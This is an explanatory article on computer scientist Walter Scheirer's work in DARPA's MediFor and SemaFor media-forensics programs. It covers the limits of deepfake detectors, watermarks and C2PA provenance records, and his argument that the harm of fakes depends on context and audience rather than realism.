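# Walter Scheirer on the limits of deepfake detection and technical fixes

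## Scheirer's work in media forensics: MediFor and SemaFor

Walter Scheirer is a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. He works in media forensics, which uses evidence in a photograph, video or recording to study whether and how someone has altered it. *Having Coffee With . . . Walter Scheirer*, a university profile by Beasley, describes him as a former hacker who began a degree in international relations and came to computing by chance through a job in a research lab. He then earned a doctorate focused on artificial intelligence and joined Notre Dame in 2015. There he worked on two programs that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up to build software that detects manipulated media. His book *A History of Fake Things on the Internet* (Stanford University Press, 2023) covers fakery from nineteenth-century darkroom tricks to ChatGPT and argues that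 the harm fakes do comes from human behavior rather than from the content itself.

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic or altered video, image or audio recording of a person, made with machine learning. Deepfakes are one kind of manipulated media, which includes anything altered or generated by any method, for any purpose, including harmless ones. A detector is software that scores how likely a piece of media is to be manipulated or machine-made, and it can run on any media. Watermarks and provenance records, two other safeguards, work only if someone has added them beforehand. A watermark is a signal that a camera or generator embeds in media when creating it, so that software can later identify the source. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file that states its origin and edits, as in the C2PA standard, known to the public as Content Credentials.

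### MediFor, 2016 to 2020

DARPA started its Media Forensics program, MediFor, in 2016, before the word "deepfake" was in use. At the time, specialists checked suspect pictures slowly, one by one, and gave qualitative opinions. In its *MediFor* summary, DARPA complained that the available tools lacked robustness and could not scale, and that no platform existed for a complete automatic analysis. It wanted a platform that would detect manipulations, report how they were made, and assess the integrity of the whole image or video.

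Scheirer worked on one of several MediFor teams, led by the electrical engineer Edward Delp at Purdue University. The team had a four-year grant of $4.4 million and included seven universities in the United States, Italy and Brazil (Purdue University, 2016). Purdue University's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics* lists Scheirer as one of nine co-principal investigators, three of them from Notre Dame. At the launch, he said the aim was to draw useful information from "massive troves of data" rather than build "small laboratory solutions for a handful of cases" (Route Fifty, *DARPA targets doctored images*, 2016).

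MediFor was designed around three kinds of check, which its program manager, Matt Turek, described in GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI*. Digital integrity checks test whether the pixels are consistent with one another. Physical integrity checks test whether the scene obeys the laws of nature, such as whether a moving boat leaves a realistic wake. Semantic integrity checks compare the image with outside knowledge. For this last kind, MediFor researchers took photographs with reliable time and place data, matched them to weather records, and trained a neural network to estimate temperature and humidity from the pixels alone. A picture warrants closer inspection if its apparent weather contradicts the records for its supposed date and place.

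Each detector produced an integrity score, and analysts could start with the lowest-scoring items. A forger who gets the pixels right may still get the shadows wrong, so the program also built what Turek, in GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, called fusion algorithms. These combined the outputs of all the detectors into one summary score for each image or video. Fusion also allowed the program to include detectors that work only on some images, such as one that tests whether light falls consistently on a face.

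The US standards institute, NIST, tested individual detectors every year for DARPA. *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from the last of these tests, in which twelve teams had entered 82 image detection systems to score 20,000 images. The best system reached an area under the curve of 0.81, meaning it had an 81% chance of giving a randomly chosen manipulated image a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. An entry from Purdue and the Politecnico di Milano did nearly as well, and it caught 43.6% of the manipulated images when its threshold was set to raise false alarms on 5% of clean ones. When systems could decline to answer, a version of that entry responded to 63% of the images and caught 47% of the manipulated ones among them.

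These figures are for single detectors, not the fused score, and they are respectable for hard material. At the scale DARPA had in mind, though, such detectors would produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 images were manipulated, a detector with a 43.6% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 44 of them, along with 495 clean images. That would help an analyst decide which images to open first, but it would be much less useful as a verdict. NIST also counted a wide range of edits as manipulation, from altered faces to cropping, resizing and blurring, regardless of the editor's motive.

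### Provenance analysis

The main contribution of Scheirer's group was in provenance analysis, which goes beyond asking whether an image was altered and tries to reconstruct which earlier images it came from, and in what order. In *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale* (2018), Moreira, Bharati and colleagues, with Scheirer as senior author, presented what they believed was the first fully automatic system to do this from start to finish on a collection of more than a million images. The work received DARPA funding through the Purdue agreement.

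One case that motivated this work was a false news story about pre-marked ballots in Ohio, which circulated before the 2016 US presidential election. The story used someone else's photograph, mirrored and partly blacked out. A detector might flag the edits, but finding the original would prove that the photograph had been altered.

The first step is retrieval. The software describes each image in the collection by up to 5,000 small distinctive patches, or about five billion descriptions for the whole collection. Half of each image's patches are the strongest corners and blobs, and the other half are spread out so that plain areas such as skin or sky are also covered. The software then scores the stored images by how well their patches match those of the query image. A composite picture usually has a host, which supplies the background, and one or more donors, which supply pasted-in objects.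 Hosts are easy to find because they share so much with the query. Donors may share only a shark or a paddle board, so the system sets aside the near-copies from its first results and searches again with what remains. This second search also finds relatives of the donors that share nothing directly with the query.

Next comes comparison in pairs. For every two candidates the software counts the patches that match and also keep a consistent geometry, meaning that one shift, rotation and change of size carries all of them from one image to the other. Many matches mean a close relationship, but a count of matches is the same in both directions and so cannot identify the parent. For that, the system warps and recolors image A to resemble image B, lines up the shared region, and computes the mutual information of the two patches:

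MI = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here x and y are the pixel values, from 0 to 255, at the same spot in the two patches, p(x, y) is how often that pair of values occurs, and the sum runs over all pairs. The software then repeats the process from B to A. If it turns A into B more accurately than B into A, A is probably the ancestor. Cropping and compression remove detail, so it should be easier to reproduce a copy from the original than the original from a copy.

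In the last step, the system assembles the graph, with images as points and arrows running from source to derivative. It links near-copies into a chain. When a chain ends, the system picks the image in the graph with the most matches among the images not yet placed and starts a new branch there.

Retrieval worked well. On a NIST test with 65 queries and over a million irrelevant images, the top 50 results contained on average 90.7% of the images they should have. Determining the arrows worked less well. The table shows scores for the group's main direction-finding method, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and wrong items.

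| Test set | Correct images in the graph | Correct arrows |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, with the system's own retrieval | 0.853 | 0.353 |
| NIST, with perfect retrieval supplied | 0.931 | 0.124 |
| Composites by a professional artist, perfect retrieval | 0.975 | 0.102 |
| Reddit, perfect retrieval | 0.757 | 0.037 |

The arrows were less accurate with perfect retrieval, because the pool contained more related images and there were more ways to connect them wrongly. Reversible edits, such as a change of brightness, also leave little trace of which version came first.

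Moreira and colleagues built the Reddit set from "Photoshop battles," a forum where people compete to make the funniest altered version of a photograph. They used the reply threads to establish which images were derived from which, producing 184 graphs with 10,421 images. Some source images were missing. Other images were linked by a joke, such as a resemblance between the people in them, which software cannot detect by comparing pixels. The researchers concluded that the general problem "is not solved" and that software would probably need information from outside the image.

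Speed, at least, is no longer the obstacle. *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis* (2025) describes a newer system that searches 10 million images in about 2.3 seconds per query.

Provenance analysis infers an image's history after the fact from related images in a collection. It differs from a provenance record, which cameras and editing programs write into the file as they go, and which helps only if they took part and the information survived. Provenance analysis needs no one's cooperation, but it has an error rate and requires a collection that happens to contain related images. If a generator produced the image from scratch, there may be no earlier source image to find.

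### SemaFor, 2020 to 2024

One of the main things detectors looked for was statistical fingerprints, the faint regularities that editing tools and image generators leave in the pixels. By the time MediFor ended, DARPA had lost confidence in them. In its *SemaFor* summary, the agency judged that a forger with modest extra data, computing power or programming effort could often defeat detectors that rely on these fingerprints. MediFor's successor, Semantic Forensics or SemaFor, looked for errors of meaning. The stock example was a computer-generated face with mismatched earrings. DARPA thought such errors gave the defender an advantage, because the forger has to get every detail right and the defender needs to find only one mistake.

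That argument holds as long as generators keep making mistakes that software can find. When DARPA (2021) announced the research teams, it quoted Turek as saying that getting all the meaning right was "currently" very difficult for a generator. The word "currently" mattered because each improvement in detection gives forgers something new to avoid.

SemaFor's three tasks were detection, attribution and characterization. Turek's example of detection was checking a news article about a protest, with photographs and a video, to see whether the buildings fit the stated location and whether the text describes the same mood as the pictures. Attribution tests whether an item comes from its supposed source. The Purdue team, for example, studied newspapers' house styles to spot articles falsely attributed to those papers. Characterization is the attempt to infer whether somebody made the item for a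 malicious purpose. It is by far the most ambitious of the three, because the evidence of intent may not be in the file. Scheirer observes in his book that people can use the same software tools for creative work and malicious deception.

Purdue again led one of the teams, and Notre Dame was the only other American university on it, according to Purdue University's *Prof. Edward J. Delp leads team developing advanced methods of identifying manipulated media* (2022). Moreira writes on the project page *SemaFor* that Notre Dame led the work on digital documents such as scientific papers, news articles and patents, and that Scheirer was one of the principal investigators. One product was a system at Purdue that checked submitted scientific papers for manipulated images and text, and for captions that made no sense beside their figures. The US Department of Health and Human Services helped fund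 that line of research.

SemaFor ended in September 2024. According to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), it left behind an open-source catalog of tools and a series of public contests, AI FORCE, which the nonprofit Digital Safety Research Institute agreed to take over. Biometric Update reported in *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* that DARPA also hired the company Aptima to turn the research into commercial products. A published evaluation, *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace*, covers 111 tasks and finds both strengths and vulnerabilities. It also concludes that the tools need to take more account of context.

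The AI FORCE contests define fake images differently from MediFor. Entrants must separate wholly AI-generated images from authentic ones, and a photograph retouched by hand can count as authentic. In NIST's 2020 test, the same photograph would have counted as manipulated.

### What "fake" meant to the engineers

Scheirer described what he took away from these projects in interviews around the publication of his book. He told Beasley that many of the computer scientists he worked with assumed that "'fake' meant bad" and so treated anything manipulated as suspect. This "didn't square with my experiences of the internet," he said. Most of the altered images his team came across were parody or satire, according to Scheirer, often made for a small group that understood the joke. He calls this participatory fakery. It did not look much like the "large-scale, automated disinformation attacks" that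 DARPA (2019) had named as SemaFor's target in a briefing for prospective bidders.

Scheirer said in Notre Dame Institute for Social Concerns' *Fake or fiction?* (2024) that his research community's message was that "the sky is falling." "I sort of believed it in the beginning," he said. The 2018 provenance paper reflects that belief. It closes with a "pressing need" for new ways to combat forgery and misinformation, though it also recommends the same software to scholars studying how memes evolve. By the time of the book, he had become a critic of his own field. In its fifth chapter, he argues that forensics specialists themselves invented many of the algorithms for hiding evidence of tampering, and often relied on mythmaking to raise the alarm about altered images. He also grants there that forensic analysis, in its proper context, can help root out harmful material.

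Scheirer's description of his colleagues is a personal recollection and does not match how DARPA presented the work. DARPA wrote in its MediFor summary that "many manipulations are benign, performed for fun or for artistic value," and characterization was an attempt to tell the malicious ones from the rest. Turek compared the tools to spam filters and said that technical solutions "don't solve the entirety of the problem." The attitude Scheirer remembers is more evident in the scoring of the 2020 test, which counted both a crop and a forged face as manipulation.

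The test results also are not evidence for or against his claim that most altered images are innocuous. NIST measured how often software detected edits in images, most of which the program's own staff had made for the tests. The Reddit pictures were real images from the internet, but they came from a forum for jokes, so they cannot show how common jokes are elsewhere.

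## How far detectors, watermarks and provenance records can go

People who study fakes often call their field an arms race because each improvement in detection shows forgers what to avoid, and each better forgery forces detection to improve. Kevin Pimbblet, who directs a data science and AI center at the University of Hull, told Optics & Photonics News that telling real from fake is "quite the arms race." According to the technology writer Wendy Grossman, who reviewed *A History of Fake Things on the Internet*, Scheirer describes the making and detecting of fakes in the same way, though she does not quote him. In *The Strange History—and Even Stranger Future—of Digital Deception*, his own summary of the book, Scheirer's closest remark is milder. He writes that the tricks of film photography have "simply evolved to keep pace with technological developments."

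### Why detectors fall behind

To build a detector, developers collect real pictures and pictures from known generators, label each one, and adjust a neural network until its scores separate the two groups. Nobody specifies what makes a picture fake, so the network learns whatever differs between the groups, which is often the statistical fingerprint of one family of generators. A generator built another way leaves a different fingerprint. Its pictures lack the features that the network learned to score as suspicious, so the detector classifies them as real.

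In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues measured this problem by running leading open-source detectors on video, audio and images that had circulated in 2024. Compared with results on older academic test sets, the area under the curve, the measure NIST used for MediFor, was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. Guessing scores 0.5, so drops of that size leave the detectors little better than guessing. Commercial detectors and models retrained on the new material did better, but did not match human forensic analysts.

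Retraining a detector helps until the next generator appears, and detector makers can collect that generator's output only after its release. Open Access Government's *Wrestling with the deepfakes* (2024) adds that most detectors return a yes or no without an explanation a non-expert could follow, and that they tend to identify a fake only after it has spread.

### False alarms

When fakes are rare, most of a detector's flags would be false alarms, even if it kept pace with every generator and caught far more fakes than the MediFor entries did. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images. Among 1,000,000 images, of which 1% are fake, it would flag 9,500 fakes and 49,500 real images, so only about 16% of its flags would be right.

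In general, if π is the share of images that are fake, s the share of fakes caught and f the share of real images wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The table keeps the same detector and the same million images and changes only how common fakes are.

| Images that are fake | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
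| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

The bottom row may be realistic for widely viewed content. Hany Farid, a prominent specialist in digital forensics, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If Farid is right, a detector used on viral posts would be far more reliable than the 16% figure suggests. But this is one expert's estimate, and it covers only widely viewed content. An insurer checking customers' photographs of dented cars, or a phone company scanning everything its users send, might see a much lower rate of fakes.

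One response is to flag an image only when two detectors both classify it as fake. In the 1% case, if their errors were unrelated, the pair would flag 9,025 fakes and 2,475 real images, so 78% of the flagged images would be fake. But real detectors are often trained on similar data and misclassify the same images, so the gain would be smaller.

### Counting fingers

Fact-checkers examine pictures one at a time, usually with both software and human inspection. In March 2024 the detection service Hive Moderation rated a picture of Donald Trump leading a crowd 91.3% likely to be AI-made and named Midjourney as the generator, according to Check Your Fact's *Viral Image Purporting To Show Trump Leading Crowd Is AI Generated* (2024). A few weeks later a detection tool rated a picture that supposedly showed human meat for sale as unlikely to be AI-made. Added grain can cause such tools to make mistakes,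 according to Check Your Fact's *Facebook Image Purporting To Show Human Meat For Sale Is AI-Generated* (2024). Scheirer, whom the site had emailed, disagreed with the tool's result, pointing to nonsensical text on the labels and to hands that had five fingers in some places and four in others.

He gave several such opinions that year and often pointed to hands as a clue. On April 25 he told USA Today that the hands and "unnaturally-rendered fingers" in another picture were clear indications of AI, according to a University of Notre Dame list of press remarks. In August he noted a woman with six fingers beside Trump in an image, Sellers (2024) reported in *Viral Image Of Trump Posing With Black Female Supporters Is AI-Generated*.

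The clue was already weakening. In a March 15 USA Today article, probably about the crowd picture, Scheirer said the original had several hallmarks of AI that were "less prominent in the more recent version." In August, CU Boulder Today (2024) described six-fingered hands as something AI images had often shown "in the past."

A clue such as bad hands becomes less useful as image generators improve. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of fakes have bad hands and 1% of real photographs seem to, because of blur or a hidden finger. Bad hands are then 60 times as common among fakes as among real photographs, and seeing good hands cuts the odds of a fake by more than half. If generators improve until only 5% of fakes have bad hands, bad hands are only five times as common among fakes, and seeing good hands barely changes the odds.

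AI-generated images still sometimes contain malformed hands. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Athletes With Medals Flipping The Bird* (2026) identifies malformed hands and unnaturally bent fingers in a picture of a crowd behind Trump. The following month, fabricated pictures of Trump kissing an aide drew millions of views before the Washington Post used detection tools from OpenAI and Google to trace them to generative AI. *Images of Trump kissing Natalie Harp went viral. They're AI-generated fakes* (Nover and Waldvogel, 2026) reports that a commenter had already spotted a sixth finger.

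But looking for visual errors can also discredit real pictures. In September 2024, people on X claimed that a photograph of relatives of Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, was AI-generated because some of them seemed to have four fingers. Lead Stories (2024) checked a sharper original and found no such irregularities; one woman's little finger was out of view. On August 23, an X post had claimed that AI produced the Associated Press photograph of Trump raising a fist after the July assassination attempt. The genuine photograph shows a normal hand. O'Rourke (2024) explains in *No, this isn't an AI-generated photo of Trump raising his fist* that the hand with six fingers was in an altered copy.

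### Does the defender have the advantage?

SemaFor was based on a more hopeful view of the arms race, in which a single semantic error is enough to expose a forger. Scheirer used this kind of evidence himself in June 2024, when he judged a picture of Trump's supposed arrest to be AI-made. He told Check Your Fact that one of the police officers seemed to be wearing two different badges (*Image Of Trump Appearing To Be Apprehended By Police Is AI-Generated*, 2024).

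The argument's arithmetic is sound. If a picture has 100 details that someone could check, and a generator gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, then the whole picture is right only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), and the defender has at least one error to find in the other 63% of cases.

That advantage shrinks quickly as forgeries improve. If a forger gets each detail right 99.9% of the time, only about 10% of pictures contain an error, and the forger can make several versions and post the best one. Detection software that misreads one detail in a thousand will also find a false error in about 10% of real photographs. A single apparent error proves that a picture is fake only if real scenes never produce anything like it, but people do wear odd earrings, and badges do reflect light strangely.

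In 2026, generators in everyday use still made mistakes that strangers on social media could spot, as the kissing pictures showed. However, published fact-checks overrepresent such mistakes, because a fake with no visible error gives the checker less to point out and may never attract suspicion. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher at the University at Buffalo, argued in spring 2026 that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate."

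Defenders keep one advantage even as generators improve, because a forger who perfects a picture still cannot edit other people's records of the same event. For the crowd picture, Lead Stories also searched the Getty and AP photo archives and watched PBS video of the event, and found no one making the gesture. This check works for a public event with many cameras, but it is of little use for a private conversation or a voice on the telephone.

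### What a mark proves

Lyu expects the main defense to move from human judgment to infrastructure such as signed provenance records, together with forensic tools like the one Lyu's own lab offers. Farid similarly talks about "trust infrastructure" in an interview with Scientific American. The idea is to have the camera or generator record where a file came from, so that people don't have to guess.

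Under the C2PA standard, the software that creates or edits a file writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file's origin and changes. It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's exact contents, and signs both the manifest and the hash digitally. To check the file, other software recomputes the hash, tests the signature, and looks up the signer on a list of trusted parties. If all three checks succeed, the file has not changed since signing and the named signer vouched for the statements.

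The statements may still be false or leave out what matters to the viewer. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes a subtler case in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine news photograph. The tool truthfully records that AI modified the picture. If a website then shows only a label such as "AI-modified," viewers may dismiss a real event as fake. Showing the original and the edited region would serve them better.

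Signed records are also easy to lose. A screenshot does not carry the manifest, and recompressing a picture changes its hash even if it looks the same. An invisible watermark is in the pixels, so it usually survives routine handling. Finding one is good evidence that a particular company's generator made or altered the picture, but not of how much the generator changed or why. The lack of a watermark proves very little, because the picture may come from a generator that adds none, or someone may have removed it. Young and colleagues cite research that achieved near-perfect removal with minimal loss of quality.

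An ideal watermark would survive ordinary changes, resist forgery, and be readable by anyone. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) reports that no existing scheme has all three properties. Signed metadata resists forgery and anyone can check it, but it is easily lost. Watermarks survive changes better but lack the protection of a signature. The paper proves that a scheme with all three properties can exist, but its authors judged that building one would take a leap in deep learning. A public detector would also let attackers check whether their attempts to remove a watermark had worked.

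Text is harder still. A text watermark nudges a model's choice between words that fit equally well, such as "start" and "begin," so that a long passage shows a statistical pattern. Anthropic and Google both mark text this way. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy institute, points out that such a mark shows only that a language model was probably involved. It cannot distinguish an essay that AI wrote from one whose grammar AI corrected, which matters to people writing in a second language.

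Adoption of watermarks and provenance records is uneven. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators and C2PA-style labeling in 18%. Several recent cameras and phones, including models from Nikon, Leica, Canon and Google, can sign what they capture. Most files in circulation still carry no provenance record, so for now a missing record is no reason to suspect a picture.

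### Combining the methods

The obvious step is to use watermarks and signed records together, since watermarks survive what destroys signed records but lack the certainty that signatures provide. Young and colleagues worked through what a checker might find if a file had a signed manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, which is a code that software computes from a picture's general appearance and compares with a database of known files. Allowing for attacks and errors, they counted 60 possible combinations of results, of which only 20 justified high confidence.

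In all 20, either the file still has a valid manifest and its hash matches, or the manifest is gone but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file. The watermark helps the checker find the lost manifest, but the proof still comes from the hash. If a social media site has recompressed the picture, the watermark may lead to the right manifest but the hash will no longer match, so the checker has a useful lead but no proof.

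The 20 in 60 figure counts kinds of result, so it does not mean that a third of online pictures could pass. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable result until C2PA is more widely used. They advise websites to show the public only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals, including fingerprint matches, to forensic investigators. People would then see fewer misleading labels, but they would get no information about most pictures.

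High confidence also requires that generation and signing take place in a secure online service. An ordinary offline camera does not qualify because its owner may be able to tamper with it, so the study recommends secure hardware inside the device. It also concedes that advanced attackers such as nation states could probably defeat all three methods. These admissions carry some weight because Microsoft co-founded the C2PA coalition and has an interest in its success. Nemecek and colleagues showed that a valid provenance record and a watermark on the same image can contradict each other even though each passes its own check.

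The case for combining methods is therefore strongest where both sides want the truth known, such as when a news agency wants readers to confirm that a photograph is its own. It is weaker against a determined forger, who can choose tools that leave no marks. Microsoft's internal analysis also found that, for some kinds of risk, none of the three methods would greatly reduce the eventual harm.

### Marking becomes law

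Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, and the law firm COBALT notes that July's amendments to the Act did not postpone it. Providers of systems on the market before August 2 have until December 2, 2026, to comply, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Fines can reach 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

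The law requires robust and reliable marking only as far as is technically feasible, a large qualification given the state of watermarking. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes a voluntary code that sets out ways to comply. California's AI Transparency Act is more ambitious in its wording, calling for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove," again where feasible. Young and colleagues think this is beyond current technology.

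Scheirer does not appear to have commented publicly on watermarks or provenance records. They do not come up in his 2023 interviews with IEEE Spectrum and Nautilus (*Stop Worrying About Deepfakes*) or in his own summary of the book, so applying his argument to them is an inference. His complaint to Beasley about colleagues who equated fake with bad would apply here too, since a machine-readable mark is the same on a joke and on a forgery. The EU rules partly allow for this, because the separate duty to label deepfakes visibly has special provisions for satire and art.

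Scheirer might prefer a detailed provenance record to a bare label. A record that shows the original photograph and the edited region gives viewers much of what his group's provenance software was designed to reconstruct, and lets them decide whether the change matters.

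## Scheirer's argument that context matters more than realism

In March 2020 Scheirer was still warning about deepfakes of world leaders, but by May 2021 his focus had shifted. In *Meme Warfare*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Yankoski, Scheirer and Weninger (2021) observed that deepfakes had not influenced the 2020 US presidential election or yet shaped major world events. They argued that cruder material could be far more influential, so AI countermeasures should "focus on popular, not perfect, fakes." A perfect fake is realistic enough to pass as a true record of an event, while a popular fake is widely shared, however obvious the alteration.

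Yankoski and colleagues were still advising engineers when they pointed out that social media platforms were building AI that looked for harmful posts mainly by analyzing text, which would miss much of the disinformation in photos, videos, audio and memes. Scheirer's book, published in December 2023, focuses less on detection. He wrote it during a fellowship in the 2020–21 academic year, according to Beasley, so he was working on both projects at about the same time. In the first chapter, he describes his method as "scrutinizing messages, not the integrity of the medium conveying them."

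Scheirer argues that most manipulated media is parody, satire or memes. In his view, perfect fakes rarely persuade people, because witnesses and other records contradict them, while crude or openly altered content spreads further and has more influence. Whether a fake does harm therefore depends on who sees it and how they use it, and a detector measures neither.

### How common are the jokes?

Much of Scheirer's evidence that fakes are mostly jokes comes from his students, whom he sent to look for manipulated media online. He writes in the book that they found "no deepfakes" and very few realistic alterations that might deceive a viewer. Nearly all the manipulated political content they found was memes, which people remix and pass on.

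Nautilus describes the assignment as a search for AI-doctored videos, while *How dangerous are deepfakes?* (2023), a blog post on a New Yorker essay about the book, mentions manipulated photographs. Neither source gives the number of items, the sites the students searched or the rule they used to classify what they found. The search probably predates the image generators that became widely available in 2022.

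A bigger problem is that people who search for fakes mostly find the ones that look fake. Suppose that 80 of every 100 altered images are memes and 20 are convincing forgeries, and that searchers recognize every meme but only one forgery in ten. They would find 80 memes and 2 forgeries, and conclude that 98% of altered images are memes. Students searching public sites would also miss a cloned voice in a phone call or a sexual image in a private chat.

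The book's case studies can show how participatory fakery works, from making memes to inventing personas, but not how common it is. They therefore cannot establish that the "vast majority" of online fakes are clever and harmless pranks, although the Borneo Bulletin review *Online hoaxes may matter less than we fear* credits them with demonstrating this.

Better counts exist for elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had recorded in elections during 2024. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports no deceptive intent in 39 of them. One candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution. Half is well short of "nearly all," but WIRED was listing known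 incidents, and an alarming fake is more likely to make the news than a silly one.

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) reports findings closer to Scheirer's view. It draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, political consultants and influencers, around the two countries' 2024 elections. Most of the fact-checkers and others working to counter propaganda had expected deceptive attacks on candidates, but saw few compared with other uses of AI. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious.

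The Indian creators' reasons differ from the one Scheirer gives. He told Nautilus that "people just want to connect with other people," while the creators wanted to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If creators keep their fakes open because they fear consequences, anonymous or foreign operators have less reason to do so. Daepp and colleagues also describe propagandists using AI to reword one message many times, so that it seems to come from many people. Such posts are neither memes nor perfect fakes, and a search for doctored pictures would not find them.

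### When witnesses can answer

Scheirer explains why perfect fakes fail by borrowing from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who called truth "what we cannot change." He stresses the word "we." If many people saw an event, recorded it and told others about it, a forger has to overcome all of their accounts. His main example is the deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky that appeared shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, in which he seemed to ask his forces to stand down. The soldiers stayed in their trenches because too many people in the war had connections to Zelensky's government and knew he had not said this.

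*How dangerous are deepfakes?* recounts a similar argument by the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote, that people rarely judge evidence by eye alone. They ask where it came from, check with others, and consider whether they would have heard about the event if it were real. Fact-checkers still catch fakes this way. In October 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Indiana Fan Who Looks Like Charlie Kirk* used the Fox broadcast of a football game to debunk a picture of a supposed fan who resembled the late activist.

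All these cases involve public events. If each viewer independently has a probability p of knowing something that contradicts a fake, the chance that at least one of n viewers can expose it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, a fake seen by 1,000 people will almost certainly reach someone who knows better, while one seen by three people has about a 3% chance of doing so. The formula favors Scheirer's argument, since it assumes that the person who knows better speaks up and that others listen. Even so, this protection weakens quickly as the audience shrinks. Most victims of a fake also can't respond on national television, as a president can.

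A fake can also do harm before people recognize it. In spring 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon set off a brief sell-off in the stock market. The hoax soon collapsed, as one would expect from Scheirer's argument, and prices recovered. But anyone who had sold at the lower price lost money. The Nautilus interview with Scheirer opens with the picture, though he does not discuss it in his answers.

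People check only what seems worth checking. Mark Satta, a philosopher at Wayne State University who studies how people acquire knowledge from one another, describes being fooled himself in *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice (That I Know Of)* (Satta, 2026). He acknowledges in the title that there may have been others he didn't notice.

### Crude fakes and false captions

During the 2020 campaign, a viral video appeared to show Joe Biden wearing a hidden wire on the debate stage. The "wire" was a crease in his shirt. Yankoski and colleagues used the episode to show how effective a simple misrepresentation can be. The footage was unaltered, so a perfect detector would have correctly classified it as authentic.

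Scheirer argues in the book that a fake image could be "more effective in a democracy if it were ..." Witnesses can deny the factual claim made by a realistic forgery, but a picture of a candidate as a superhero makes no such claim, and a sympathetic audience can enjoy and share it anyway. He told IEEE Spectrum that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign understood this and made "outrageous meme-style images" that looked like parody but carried a serious political message. Russian operatives also used memes. According to Alan Cunningham in the Cornell Policy Review, every example of Russian disinformation that lawyers for Google, Facebook and Twitter provided at congressional hearings in 2017 was a meme.

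Later counts support the claim that crude fakes are more common. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes," made without AI, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1. One cheap fake from India used jump cuts to remove the word "not," so that the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi seemed to predict victory for Narendra Modi.

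That edit was crude, but its maker clearly meant to deceive people. The prevalence of cheap fakes therefore supports Scheirer's view that realism matters little, but it undercuts the idea that most fakery is innocent. The counts also don't measure influence. A meme with ten million views may not have changed anyone's vote, and Scheirer offers no measurement of what the 2016 images did. Kapoor and Narayanan think misinformation succeeds mainly with people who already agree with it. If they are right, memes would mostly strengthen existing loyalties rather than change people's minds.

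Realistic fakes may do the same. Schiff, a researcher, told PolitiFact for *Not the AI election* that deepfakes in 2024 seemed to stir partisan hostility and cement misleading views of candidates "quite effectively". If so, popular and perfect fakes differ less than the 2021 article suggests, because a deepfake can also work on people who don't much care whether it is real.

Cheap fakes might also have been common because they were cheap, an advantage they have now largely lost. NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* found that OpenAI's video app could turn a short written description into a realistic ten-second clip, typically in under five minutes. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that cost was ever the main obstacle. They estimated what similar content would have cost without AI for each of the 39 deceptive cases, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars.

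### What a perfect detector would flag

Scheirer's last step concerns what a detector measures. The previous section dealt with detectors that make mistakes, but his objection would apply to one that made none. Take an invented collection of 1,000,000 images, of which 300,000 are altered and 3,000 of those are harmful deceptions. A perfect manipulation detector flags all 300,000 altered images and nothing else. Only 1% of its flags matter:

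3,000 / 300,000 = 0.01

If a person then spent one minute on each flagged image, the review would take 5,000 hours, including 50 hours on harmful images. The real proportion of harmful images among those flagged could be even lower. Scheirer writes that nearly everything people share on social media has been altered in some way, often because a phone camera improved it without the user noticing. If the detector counted those changes too, it would flag almost the whole collection, and about 0.3% of the flagged images would be harmful.

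The detector would also miss harm that involves no alteration. If 2,000 genuine pictures with harmful false captions like the Biden video's were added, it would flag none of them. It would then find 3,000 of the 5,000 harmful posts, or 60%, despite making no errors in detecting alteration.

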